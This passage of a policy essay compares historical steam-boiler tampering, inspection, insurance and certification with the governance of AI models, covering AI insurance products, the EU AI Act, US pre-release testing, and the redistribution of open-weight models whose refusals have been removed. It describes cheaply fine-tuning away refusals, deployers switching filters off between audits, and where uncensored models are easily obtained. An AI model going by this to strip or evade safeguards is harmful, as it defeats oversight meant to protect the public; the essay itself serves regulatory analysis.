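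The explosion rate did fall. Fressoz gives 4.9 explosions a year per 10,000 boilers for 1882–1892. Bartrip counts 36 to 42 explosions a year in the early 1880s, which is 3.0 to 4.2 per 10,000 if there were 100,000 to 120,000 boilers. Selection alone would not have lowered the rate, but stronger steel and better riveting could have, even without inspection. Inspection probably prevented some explosions, though fewer than a simple comparison of two with six suggests.

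The Colorado Office of the Inspector of Steam Boilers, a new state office, began inspecting boilers in 1889. It reported 990 defects in its first 424 boilers, of which 279 were dangerous, or about 66 per 100 boilers. *The Locomotive*, the monthly magazine of the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, reported 681 dangerous defects in the 9,204 boilers the company's inspectors visited in November 1889, or about 7 per 100.

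Repeated visits could explain the ninefold gap if they had already led Hartford's customers to repair their worst faults. But Hartford may also have accepted only good boilers, or Colorado's inspector may have used the word "dangerous" more freely. The gap is too large to ignore, but it doesn't show how much the inspections contributed.

Hartford's work did not visibly reduce explosions across the United States. Hartford counted 170 explosions in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, and 180 in 1889, though the later figure counted each boiler separately when several burst together. The number of boilers in use was probably growing, which could hide a fall in the rate of explosions per boiler. Fressoz thinks Hartford attracted too few customers to have the effect that insurers had in Britain.

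### Overloaded valves in Hartford's reports

Hartford's inspectors also recorded the overloaded valves they found, a more direct measure of tampering than explosion rates. The company published the results each month, along with the number of boilers examined.

| | February 1869 | January 1871 |
|---|---|---|
| Boilers examined | 332 | 1,030 |
| Overloaded valves | 22 | 40 |
| Overloaded valves per 100 boilers | 6.6 | 3.9 |
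| Dangerously overloaded valves | 3 | 12 |
| Dangerously overloaded valves per 100 boilers | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Defects of all kinds per 100 boilers | 68 | 42 |
| Dangerous defects of all kinds per 100 boilers | 8 | 16 |

The rate of overloaded valves fell by 41% in two years. If the boilers were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 27. They were not, because an engineman who overloaded one valve might well overload every valve in the boiler house. In the earlier month, inspectors saw 332 boilers on only 180 visits, so a few factories with many overloaded valves could have raised the rate considerably.

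Defects of all kinds fell by 39% over the same period, almost exactly as much as overloaded valves did. This suggests a common cause, such as better boilers joining the scheme or inspectors recording fewer small faults, rather than enginemen becoming more reluctant to tamper. Dangerously overloaded valves did not become rarer, although three cases in the earlier month are too few for a firm conclusion.

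Even these counts include more than tampering. Hartford described the three dangerous valves of 1869 as inoperative from "excessive loading and neglect". One had a crooked spindle, and somebody had added weight to it, perhaps to stop it leaking. Another had rusted to its seat, and the third had a rusted joint. At least two of the three could have stopped working without anyone touching them.

Hartford's table for 1915, which Fitch reproduces, lists 1,489 overloaded valves, 453 of them dangerous. Overloaded valves made up 9.3% of all defects in January 1871 but only 0.8% in 1915. Part of that fall could come from changes in what inspectors recorded, since the later table adds headings for leaking tubes and faulty brickwork settings. A comparison with faulty pressure gauges is fairer, because inspectors check gauges and valves on the same visit and both reports list them. Inspectors found 74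 overloaded valves for every 100 faulty pressure gauges in January 1871, and 19 for every 100 in 1915.

Fitch gives no number of boilers for 1915, but inspection figures from 1889 suggest an upper limit on the rate of overloaded valves. Hartford's inspectors were making boiler inspections at a pace of about 110,000 a year in November 1889. If they made at least as many in 1915, they found no more than 1.4 overloaded valves per 100 inspections, compared with 3.9 in January 1871. Hartford found 70% more defects in 1915 than in 1889, so the company had probably grown and the true rate was probably lower.

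This is the best evidence in the boiler record that overloading became less common, at least among insured boilers. It covers one company, compares a single month with a whole year, and depends on an assumption about how many boilers the company inspected. It also does not show that inspection caused the fall.

### What else could explain the fall

A young insurer inspects many boilers for the first time, while an established one mostly reinspects boilers it already knows. Suppose inspectors find overloaded valves on 7% of first visits and 2% of later ones. If first visits fall from half of all inspections to a tenth, the average falls from 4.5% to 2.5%, even though both groups of owners behave as before. Such a fall would still be a success for inspection, because it would mean that owners corrected their valves after the first visit, but it would not be evidence about uninsured boilers.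 Hartford could have settled the question by publishing separate figures for first and later visits.

The insured group changed in other ways as well. Fitch mentions that insurers also covered heating boilers, which had a much better record than boilers that drove machinery. The owner of an office building gained little from extra steam, so a larger share of heating boilers would have lowered the rate of overloading even if no owner behaved differently. After the early 1880s, owners also had less reason to hide a high pressure from the insurer. Enclosed spring valves had no lever to hang a weight on, so their spread could have reduced tampering even at factories that no inspector visited.

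Owners may also have learned when to expect the inspector, in which case the published rate could have fallen while tampering continued.

By January 1888, Hartford's inspectors had recorded 799,582 boiler inspections and 93,022 dangerous defects. These totals do not show how many boilers were dangerous at any one time, because inspectors visited the same boiler many times and one boiler could have several dangerous defects. Readers often overlooked how the company counted, and Babcock & Wilcox concluded that more than one boiler in nine was in a dangerous condition.

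### Insurance for AI systems

Some insurers have responded to AI by refusing to cover it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional clauses for use from January 2026 that remove coverage for generative AI claims from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to almost any claim connected with the use of AI.

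An exclusion makes the deployer pay for its own accidents, as Fairbairn wanted. This avoids moral hazard but leaves the insurer no reason to send an inspector. A large company with a lot to lose may become more careful, but a small one that could not pay a large claim has little more to fear than before.

Other insurers have begun to sell AI cover. In April 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI products that perform worse than expected. One example was a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it, much as Hartford examined boilers.

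That kind of policy needs a record of the safeguards as well as the accuracy, because a chatbot's harmful answers may look the same whether its filter stopped working or the deployer switched it off. Insurance is meant to cover the first kind of failure. If the deployer switched the filter off to make the chatbot faster, paying the claim would reward the tampering.

Hartford Steam Boiler now belongs to Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers. Munich Re has offered cover for the performance of AI models since 2018. Its main AI product protects a developer or its customers if a model makes more errors than the developer promised. The insurer therefore has a reason to examine the model's accuracy, but a highly accurate model can still answer requests it should refuse.

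The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in July 2025, came closer to the boiler insurers' approach. It combined insurance with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers issues such as harmful output, data leaks and security. Outside auditors check whether a company meets the standard. Certification lasts a year, and to keep it the company must put its agent through technical tests at least once a quarter.

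Those repeated tests are the nearest equivalent to the inspector's visits, and they would reveal a permanently removed safeguard. They are much weaker against someone who switches a filter off between tests. The engineman had to climb up and lift off the weight before the inspector arrived, but a deployer can restore a filter with one command.

The deployer's system could also record every change to its filters and permission settings and send the record straight to the insurer, a check that boiler inspectors never had. The policy could require the deployer to explain, for example, why any safeguard stayed off for more than an hour. The record would have to come from a part of the system that the deployer could not easily alter, which is feasible when the developer hosts the model but much harder when the deployer runs downloaded weights. None of the products described here was launched with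 a public promise to monitor safeguards continuously in this way.

### The warning from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, resembles AI insurance more closely than boiler insurance does, but its record is less encouraging. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, concluded that cyber insurance had improved security less than its supporters had hoped.

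Cyber insurers often relied on a questionnaire instead of an inspection. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had said it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the authentication protected only the company's firewall and not its servers. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

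Travelers avoided paying for the attack but had not prevented it. An inspector who tried to log in to a server before the policy began could have found the gap in minutes. The threat of losing cover also does little to deter customers who misunderstand the question or believe their answer is true.

Supporters of AI insurance can reply that cyber insurers became stricter once they lost money. After ransomware claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, many insurers raised prices and refused to cover companies without multi-factor authentication. Some now scan their customers' systems over the internet and warn them about weaknesses. These scans are cheap enough to repeat often, but they resemble the boiler inspector's external visits because they cannot detect most of the settings inside the company.

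AI insurance may also be workable without much past data. Fitch thought that Hartford's founders had set their first prices largely by judgement, with only the "meager experience" of the English companies as a guide. They managed with poor statistics because they had each boiler inspected. In Fitch's time, American insurers still spent about half their premium income on inspection, and he warned that any serious attempt to save on it risked a much larger rise in claims. An AI insurer that relies on a form and an annual certificate has far less protection than those insurers had.

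Losses are harder for an insurer to handle when many happen at once. Boilers in different towns generally exploded independently, so an insurer that expected two explosions a year would almost never have faced more than ten. Suppose instead that an insurer's customers all use the same AI model, which each year has a 1% chance of a flaw that causes accidents at 200 of them. The average is still two accidents a year, but when the flaw occurs, the insurer faces all 200 at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which shows how quickly one supplier's mistake can reach many customers.

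An insurer can protect itself against such an event by limiting how much it pays or by excluding failures of widely used models. But inspecting deployers would not prevent the flaw, because only the developer can correct the model. Inspection is more useful when a deployer has switched off a filter, because that deployer can switch it back on.

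## Compulsory codes and certificates

An insurer can inspect only the boilers whose owners buy its policy, and in Britain about half never did. Governments can make precautions compulsory through codes and certificates. A code sets rules for building and fitting equipment, such as how thick a boiler's plates must be and what kind of safety valve it needs. A certificate is official permission to run a particular boiler, usually up to a stated pressure and for a limited time. The owner can renew it only after an inspection.

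A code mainly applies before the boiler reaches its owner. It can require a valve that is hard to overload, or plates strong enough to survive some overloading, but it can't stop an engineman from interfering with the valve a year later. A certificate applies to the boiler in use. It sets a pressure limit that an inspector can check against the gauge, it requires repeat inspections, and officials can revoke it.

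These inspections, like an insurer's visits, rarely catch an overloaded valve if the engineman knows the date. An inspector can examine the inside of a boiler only when it is cold and empty, so he has to arrange that visit in advance.

### France's thickness formula

In 1828 a French government circular set a minimum thickness for boiler plates. Fressoz knows of no earlier equation that defined the legal shape of a technical object:

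t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here t is the thickness in millimetres, d is the boiler's diameter in centimetres, and n is its working pressure in atmospheres. Subtracting 1 leaves the pressure above that of the outside air, which strains the plates. A boiler one metre across that worked at five atmospheres needed plates 0.018 × 100 × 4 + 3 = 10.2 mm thick. The added 3 mm allowed for some loss of metal to rust, even in a small boiler.

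French officials wanted new boilers to be much stronger than necessary, so they worked to a safety factor of ten, meaning a sound boiler should burst only at ten times its working pressure. The Manchester Steam Users' Association recommended five. If an engineman overloads the valve by half, the French boiler still has a factor of 10 ÷ 1.5 = 6.7, and the Manchester one has 3.3. If rust has also eaten away half the thickness of the plates, the factors fall to 3.3 and 1.7. Thicker plates made tampering less dangerous but did not discourage it.

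The rule also had drawbacks. It required very thick plates for boilers with a furnace inside them, because those boilers are wide. Fairbairn, the Manchester association's leader, thought the quality of the metal mattered more than its thickness. French industrialists said the rule stifled manufacturers' initiative. In an 1860 inquiry, French boiler makers complained that British rivals could produce boilers 30% to 40% more cheaply, but they blamed the price of raw materials and the scale of British workshops, not the safety rules.

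The thickness formula may even have encouraged a safer design. At ten atmospheres, it required walls 27.3 mm thick for a shell 150 cm across but only 4.6 mm thick for a tube 10 cm across. The French engineer Julien Belleville developed a boiler that heated water inside narrow tubes and advertised it as explosion-proof. Fressoz thinks the formula played an important part in the appearance of such boilers after 1850.

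Enforcement was weak. A government mining engineer visited once a year, looked only at the outside of the boiler, and mostly checked that it had the required devices. An engineering school's 1830 manual criticized the rules for giving compliant owners legal protection when most accidents came from poor maintenance.

In January 1865 the French government gave in to the industrialists and repealed the thickness rule and the yearly visits. It kept the requirements for a second safety valve and a water-level indicator. In 1880 it again required yearly inspections, inside and out, but didn't say who should do them. By the early twentieth century, associations of boiler owners inspected about 30% of the country's boilers.

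Explosions did not obviously increase after the repeal. France had about six a year per 10,000 boilers in the 1860s and 4.8 in 1882–92. This doesn't prove the formula was useless, because boilers built under the old rule stayed in use for years after 1865, and the new inspections began before 1882.

### Germany's inspection associations

Prussia, the largest German state, also started with official formulas for plate thickness, in 1831 and 1838. *German technical associations between science, industry, and the state, 1860-1914* (Lundgreen, 1980) describes how engineers' associations attacked these formulas as petty and ineffective. The government stopped regulating construction and only tested the finished boiler under pressure.

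Boilers kept exploding, so the engineers wrote rules with the makers of iron plate and boilers. The Würzburg norms of 1881 covered the testing of materials, and the Hamburg norms of 1885 covered the strength of plates. This was a return to the detailed regulation the engineers had once opposed, but now they controlled it. In 1908 the state officially recognised their approach, and a standing committee made up mostly of engineers could update the rules as technology changed, whereas the French formula had stayed in force for 37 years.

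Inspection also moved from officials to associations. A boiler exploded at a Mannheim brewery in January 1865, and a year later boiler owners in the region set up a voluntary inspection association on the English model, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*. In 1872 Prussia agreed to accept inspections by such associations in place of its own, and from 1900 it left the work to them entirely. Inspection was still compulsory, but the inspectors now worked for associations that the boiler owners financed.

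This arrangement provided plenty of inspectors. TÜV NORD's history, *From DÜV to TÜV*, counts 273 engineers looking after 89,000 boilers at the turn of the century, or about 326 each. It also says that accidents fell rapidly after the associations took over, but TÜV NORD is one of the associations' successors and therefore not a neutral source.

### From Brockton to the ASME code

Most American states had no boiler code until the twentieth century. In 1905, an explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, that was running on an old reserve boiler. The usual explanation is a hidden crack in a riveted joint, not an overloaded valve. Another Massachusetts shoe factory had an explosion the following year, and in 1907 the state created a Board of Boiler Rules to write a compulsory code.

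Ohio adopted similar rules in 1911. Boiler makers worried that every state would write a different code, and that a boiler legal in one state could be illegal in another. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write a single set of rules and issued its first boiler code in 1914. The code had no legal force until a state or city adopted it.

States also had to trust one another's inspections. In 1919 chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which set common qualifications for inspectors and registered boilers built to the code. States could then accept a boiler with the right stamp from another state without debating its design again.

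Several of the 1914 code's rules on safety valves made tampering harder:

| Rule | Effect on tampering |
|---|---|
| A spring must hold the valve down directly | There is no lever on which to hang a weight |
| No stop valve between the boiler and the safety valve | Nobody can cut the safety valve off by turning a handle |
| The valve must show the pressure at which it is set to open | An inspector can compare it with the boiler's limit |
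| Two or more valves, except on small boilers | Disabling one is not enough |
| A lifting device on each valve | The attendant can test the valve without changing its setting |
| Valves large enough to keep the pressure within 6% of the limit | None, because this rule deals with valves that are too small |

The code could not stop someone from tightening a valve's spring later, so inspectors rely on seals. It also came too late to explain the fall in overloading shown by the best evidence. The Hartford company's inspectors were already finding far fewer overloaded valves in 1915, when the code was a year old and few states had adopted it. Earlier state rules, such as those of Massachusetts, could have had only a small effect on a national figure.

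### Explosion rates in four countries

Fressoz compares boiler explosions in four countries in 1882–92. The last column, which divides deaths by explosions, helps to show why the comparison is difficult:

| Country | Explosions a year per 10,000 boilers | Deaths a year per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.5 |
| Britain | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
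| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The table can't show whether Germany had the lowest rate because of its inspection associations or because of better boilers, since the country introduced its construction norms during the same period. The United States had the highest rate and no code, but many of its boilers worked in remote sawmills, often with poor machinery and little supervision. A code might have changed little there without inspectors willing to travel to the mills.

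Britain and France had very different policies but almost the same explosion rate. Britain had no compulsory inspection of factory boilers and relied heavily on insurers, while France still required certain safety devices and, from 1880, yearly inspection. Yet French explosions killed about twice as many people per boiler in use.

Differences in recording may explain part of this. From 1882, British law required owners to report explosions even if nobody had died. Counting more small accidents raises the number of explosions and lowers the deaths per explosion. Deaths are harder to overlook, and by that measure Britain's record was closer to Germany's than to France's.

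The number of boilers is uncertain too. The Hartford company counted 180 American explosions in 1889. At 20 explosions per 10,000 boilers, that implies about 90,000 boilers in the country. If the true number was twice as high, the American rate would fall to 10 per 10,000, still about double the British rate.

None of these figures measures tampering. Mobile steam engines on French farms had a worse safety record than factory boilers because they got less supervision and maintenance, which could have led to more overloaded valves, more rust, or both.

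### Faulty valves in Prussian state mines

Inspection reports from the Prussian state coal mines around Saarbrücken list overloaded valves separately from other valve faults. *Dampfkesselrevisionen im Bezirke der Königlichen Bergwerksdirektion Saarbrücken im Jahre 1895* reports that the mines had 650 boilers and that the inspector made 655 external inspections that year. He found 14 faulty safety valves. Eight leaked, three jammed, two had stuck from burning, and one was overloaded because somebody had hung a manhole-cover clamp on it.

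That is 0.15 overloaded valves per 100 inspections, compared with 3.9 per 100 boilers in Hartford's report for January 1871. One case is too few for a reliable rate, but even five would have made the rate only about a fifth of Hartford's. Most of the faulty valves showed no sign of tampering, and a law against overloading would not have prevented the faults in the other 13.

The inspector worked for the state organisation that owned the boilers, so these were not typical private owners. The attendants may also have known roughly when he would come. Königliche Bergwerksdirektion Saarbrücken's *Jahresbericht 1883*, an earlier annual report, describes a fixed schedule of one external inspection every year and one internal inspection every third year.

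The 1895 report also lists faults that could hide excess pressure. Eight pressure gauges read too low. On another, the mark for the highest permitted pressure was one atmosphere too high, and two had no mark. The inspector recommended supervising the attendants with gauges that record the pressure on paper, much like the registers on American steamboats.

### New Zealand's certificates and returns

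The New Zealand Parliament's *Inspection of Machinery Act 1902* linked boiler certificates directly to tampering. It required most boilers to be inspected at least once a year, though the government could allow two years for some classes. The certificate stated the permitted pressure, and the owner had to display it where workers could see it.

Section 25 made it an offence to knowingly do anything that tended to raise the pressure above the certified limit, or to help or get someone else to do it. If the pressure exceeded the limit, the law presumed the person in charge of the boiler guilty unless he could show otherwise. An inspector who read 120 psi on a boiler certified for 80 therefore had a case against that person even if nobody admitted touching the valve.

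Owners had to report any change to a boiler's fittings immediately. An inspector could cancel or suspend a certificate at any time if he thought public safety required it. The certificate did not change the owner's legal liability, which addressed the French manual's complaint that compliance could protect a careless owner.

Running a boiler without a certificate could bring a fine of £100, but exceeding the permitted pressure could bring only £10, the general maximum, because the act set no specific fine for it. The licensed drivers of the larger engines had more to lose, because the minister could disqualify them for misconduct.

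In the year to March 1908, according to the Inspection of Machinery Department (1908), inspectors examined 5,968 boilers and found 1,760 defects, of which 74 were very dangerous. Their list of defective fittings includes these entries for safety valves:

| Entry | Number | Likely connection with tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Collars fitted under spring-balance levers | 40 | Probably a precaution against overtightening |
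| Levers cut to the correct length | 29 | An overlong lever makes overloading easier |
| Incorrect weights replaced | 3 | Possible, but the weights may have been too light |
| Valves renewed or repaired | 24 | Mostly wear, as far as the list shows |
| Other parts, such as springs and valve chests | 6 | Mostly wear |

Inspectors corrected a lever or a weight on at most 32 valves, about 0.5 per 100 boilers. Many of these valves may have left the factory with the wrong lever or weight, since the department added 465 new boilers to its records that year. The list records no valve as overloaded, so it shows that inspectors made tampering harder but gives little evidence of how often they caught anyone doing it.

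The department made surprise visits to "several" steamers and found little to criticise, but the report doesn't include the number of visits or whether the inspectors checked the valves. Police also helped to catch owners who ran boilers without certificates. Any certificate system needs a way to catch such owners, or it will cover only the honest ones.

No boiler exploded in New Zealand that year. At the British rate for 1882–92, 5,968 boilers would have had about three explosions in a year, and at the German rate 1.3. Even at the German rate, chance alone would produce a year without explosions about one time in four. The result is encouraging, but one good year can't show that the certificates were responsible.

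### The tank that St Louis never inspected

The tank explosion at the St Louis box factory in 2017 shows how a modern inspection system can fail. Missouri's boiler inspection law exempted the city, which had its own rules and was responsible for inspecting pressure vessels there. CSB's *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022) found that the city never inspected the tank because the city was short of staff and the company had neglected its own legal duties.

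The company had known about corrosion in the tank since 2004 but had no programme for monitoring it, and oxygen in the water continued to corrode the steel. Yearly inspections would have given inspectors 13 chances to raise the alarm between 2004 and the explosion.

One outside inspection did take place, after the repair in 2012. The repair company held a National Board certificate for this kind of work but probably left metal in place that was thinner than the required minimum, and a separate inspection agency mistakenly accepted the repair. The CSB blamed the explosion on poor practice at the factory and the inadequate repair, and named the city's missed inspections and the agency's mistake as contributing causes.

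This is good evidence that a certificate is worth little if nobody checks the work behind it, but it is not evidence about tampering. The CSB recommended that St Louis adopt a national standard for inspecting boilers and pressure vessels in use and require inspectors to hold National Board qualifications. It also asked the National Board to tighten its rules for accepting repairs.

### What the EU AI Act asks of developers and deployers

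The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, works mostly like a code. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data and maintain a copyright policy. They must also document the model and give information to companies that build on it, though the act exempts many open-source models from the last two duties.

The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and other security threats.

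None of this directly requires a model's refusals to survive tampering. The voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 comes closer. Its signatories promise safety measures that are robust enough against jailbreaking and fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The promise resembles ASME's rule on spring valves, but a working valve already existed when ASME made its rule. The *TamperBench* results described earlier suggest that no developer can yet make an open-weight model's refusals withstand a determined attempt to remove them.

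The main duties for deployers apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who can borrow money. Developers must design these systems to allow human oversight, log what happens, and resist attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and generally keep its logs for at least six months.

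These rules can apply to tampering. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system whose instructions require an employee to review certain credit refusals. If the bank switches off the review to save time, it breaks its duty to follow the instructions and could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

But a shop that removes the refusals from an ordinary customer-service chatbot usually breaks none of these duties, because the chatbot is not high-risk. Someone who runs an uncensored model for purely personal use doesn't count as a deployer under the act.

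### When altering a model creates a developer's duties

A person who modifies a general-purpose model can take on a developer's duties for the modified version. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is:

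training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The same formula applies to fine-tuning all of a model's weights, and the number of weights doesn't change, so the modifier passes the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer used.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. By this estimate, the training took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, and the threshold is 2.4 × 10^23. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens to weaken its refusals takes 4.8 × 10^17 operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. Editing the weights directly can take even fewer operations.

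If the modifier doesn't know how much computing power the original model took, the guidelines provide a fallback threshold. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it is a third of 10^23 operations, which is still about 70,000 times the computing power used in the example. In practice, removing refusals would reach either threshold only as part of a huge retraining project.

The threshold is sensible because without it, every small company that adapted a model to its own products might have to document it like a developer. But the amount of computing power used to change a model doesn't show how much protection the change removed. A boiler law based on the same principle would regulate an owner who replaced a third of the plates, but not one who hung 50 lb of iron on the safety valve.

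The rule for high-risk systems is different and has no computing threshold. Anyone who substantially modifies one takes over the developer's duties. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it affects whether the system meets the act's requirements. Anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use also takes over these duties. A recruitment company that stripped the safeguards from its screening software could therefore become its developer in law and have to show that the altered version complied.

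### The Commission's powers and the missing standards

The act makes little use of renewable certificates. Developers of most high-risk systems assess their own products. Where an independent body must issue a certificate, the certificate lasts up to four or five years, depending on the type of system, whereas boiler owners in New Zealand usually had to renew theirs every year.

General-purpose models don't need a certificate. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from their developers and evaluate the models itself. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

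These powers resemble an inspector's right to enter the boiler house, but they don't include a yearly visit. They apply only to developers of general-purpose models, so the Commission can't use them against a hobbyist who publishes an uncensored copy and stays below the computing threshold. Ordering the original developer to withdraw the model would not remove copies that others have made.

Inspectors also need something definite to check. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness in high-risk systems, and technical standards are supposed to turn such terms into tests. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A draft standard on quality management reached public consultation only in October 2025, and it covers how a company runs its procedures, not whether a particular filter is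 switched on.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, most of which were due to start in August 2026. They would instead start by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and by August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. The delay would give companies time to learn what compliance involves, but it would postpone the act's strongest rules for deployers who disable safeguards.

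### American testing before release

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement.

In practice the government has sometimes acted as though it could refuse permission. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these actions amount to licensing.

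A boiler owner knew what pressure his certificate allowed, and in New Zealand anyone could read an inspector's record book for free. By contrast, The Information reported in November 2026 that the American government would not release information about its AI testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials test how easily somebody could remove a model's safeguards, or only how the model behaves with them in place.

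Even a thorough test before release would cover only the developer's version. If a deployer downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals, people will be using a model that the government hasn't tested. Repeated checks of deployed systems could catch some of these changes, but a 30-day period before release gives nobody a reason to check again afterward.

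## Where boilers and AI models differ

The case for using boiler remedies on AI models relies on five premises:

1. An inspector can find the equipment.
2. Anyone who wants to disable the safeguards on many units has to alter each one separately.
3. The owner suffers when the equipment fails.
4. Investigators can establish the cause afterwards.
5. Most people who tamper want more output and don't intend any harm.

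If all five hold, inspectors can catch tampering, each act of tampering endangers one site, owners have their own reasons to be careful, and penalties can reach and deter the culprits. The premises were roughly true of a factory boiler. For an AI model, they depend on who runs it:

| Premise | Model on the developer's servers | Company running open weights | Anonymous individual running open weights |
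|---|---|---|---|
| An inspector can find it | Yes | Usually, with access to the company's systems | Rarely |
| Each unit needs separate alteration | Mostly, because customers can't copy the model | No | No |
| The owner suffers | Partly | Partly | Hardly at all |
| Investigators can establish the cause | Often, from the developer's records | Only if the company keeps records | Rarely |
| Tamperers want output, not harm | Probably most of them | Probably most of them | Unknown |

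### Finding the model

A hosted model is easier to find than a boiler because the developer advertises it. An inspector still needs legal authority or the developer's cooperation to check whether its filters are on.

A company that runs open weights on its own machines is a little harder to inspect. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on exposed model servers, explains that the Ollama software can list every model it holds and show the prompt template for each. An inspector with access could get an inventory in seconds. But a company can rename a model, so the inspector would also have to test the model's answers or compare its files with the developer's originals.

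*Ollama in the Wild* points out that the same software also runs on laptops. The scans that found exposed servers cannot detect a laptop that accepts no outside connections. Someone who rents a cloud computer is easier to trace, because the cloud company bills them.

### One alteration, many copies

One person who removes a model's refusals can supply everyone who wants the result. 10a Labs found that other people repackaged each uncensored original 2.4 times on average. One account's 192 originals led to about 1,800 compressed copies, or more than nine each. Originals from other accounts averaged about two.

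At least 1,055 accounts had published an original, and 61% of them had published only one, but three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies. The largest of the three takes requests from the public. 10a Labs therefore calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply chain, where action against a few accounts would affect the most models.

One of those three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 compressed copies it had published. 10a Labs reports that copies of the models remain available elsewhere, but doesn't say how many of the 936 this covers. The removal did not affect the original models, which other people had published, so anyone could compress them again.

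The developer of a hosted model controls it centrally, so repairing a filter protects every customer at once, whereas a boiler inspector had to persuade owners one by one. Users can share a jailbreak, but it works only until the developer blocks it.

### What hosting sites can remove

A site such as Hugging Face can delete a repository, close an account or leave a model out of its search results, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded or see what they do with them.

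Removing every public copy of an altered model is difficult too. Suppose a site has a 90% chance of finding and deleting each repository that holds one. If there is an original and two copies, the chance of removing all three is 0.9³, or 73%. With an original and nine copies, the chance of removing all ten falls to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. This assumes that the site finds each repository independently, and a site that could recognise related models would do better.

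Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can show whether two models share an ancestor. Comparing one pair takes little computation, but mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and the site may receive thousands of new models a day. The tests also work poorly on blends of several models. Developers can build a watermark, a hidden identifying mark, into a model's weights, but compression can make it undetectable, and most redistributors compress the models they share. These methods are more useful to a developer who already suspects a particular model than to a site that has to check every model.

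Sites could start with keyword searches, since people who publish altered models usually advertise the missing refusals. If sites deleted everything labelled "uncensored", uploaders would probably switch to duller names, but casual users would still have a harder time finding the models. Convenience seems to matter a great deal. Of the applications 10a Labs studied, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, and only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, powers 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama's library offers it and a programmer can add it with one command.

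Ollama could inconvenience hundreds of projects by dropping one family of models, but a determined programmer would get them elsewhere, perhaps from ModelScope or Gitee, two Chinese sites that the study did not search.

Removal can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. The third-largest redistributor has converted more than 26,000 models, and no more than 6% of them are uncensored. Closing its account would remove thousands of ordinary models. Deleting individual repositories would be fairer, but slower.

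### Who gets hurt

Boiler explosions did not always physically harm the owner. Hartford Steam Boiler's magazine listed 18 explosions for November 1889. One killed the owner of a threshing engine in Dakota, and another left a Wisconsin sawmill owner with injuries that the magazine reported as likely fatal. At the collieries and steelworks on the list, the dead were employees, but the owners still lost property, including $15,000 worth at a New Jersey steelworks.

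When an AI model causes harm, the deployer's equipment is usually undamaged. A developer or a well-known company may lose customers or face a lawsuit if somebody traces the harm to its model. An anonymous person who uses an altered model to write a convincing scam email loses nothing and can keep using the model.

Agents are a partial exception, because a programmer who turns off an agent's permission prompts may lose his own files. That gives him a reason to be careful that the scammer doesn't have.

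### Tracing the cause

A boiler explosion left wreckage to examine, but the wreckage did not always reveal the cause. A recollection in Farm Collector, a magazine about old farm machinery, describes an engine that exploded near Pittsford, Michigan, and killed its operator, Steadman, who was alone with it. The writer examined the wreckage and ruled out low water. He guessed that Steadman had screwed down the safety valve to get enough power for a large cutting machine, but added that nobody would ever know.

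An inspector could sometimes find the likely cause of a boiler explosion in a short visit. British Columbia's *Sixth Annual Report* on boiler inspection describes the explosion of a boiler too small for the province's inspection law to cover. The company refused to allow a full investigation, but the inspector noticed a stop valve between the boiler and its safety valve. Somebody had closed the stop valve the day before and had evidently not reopened it before raising steam.

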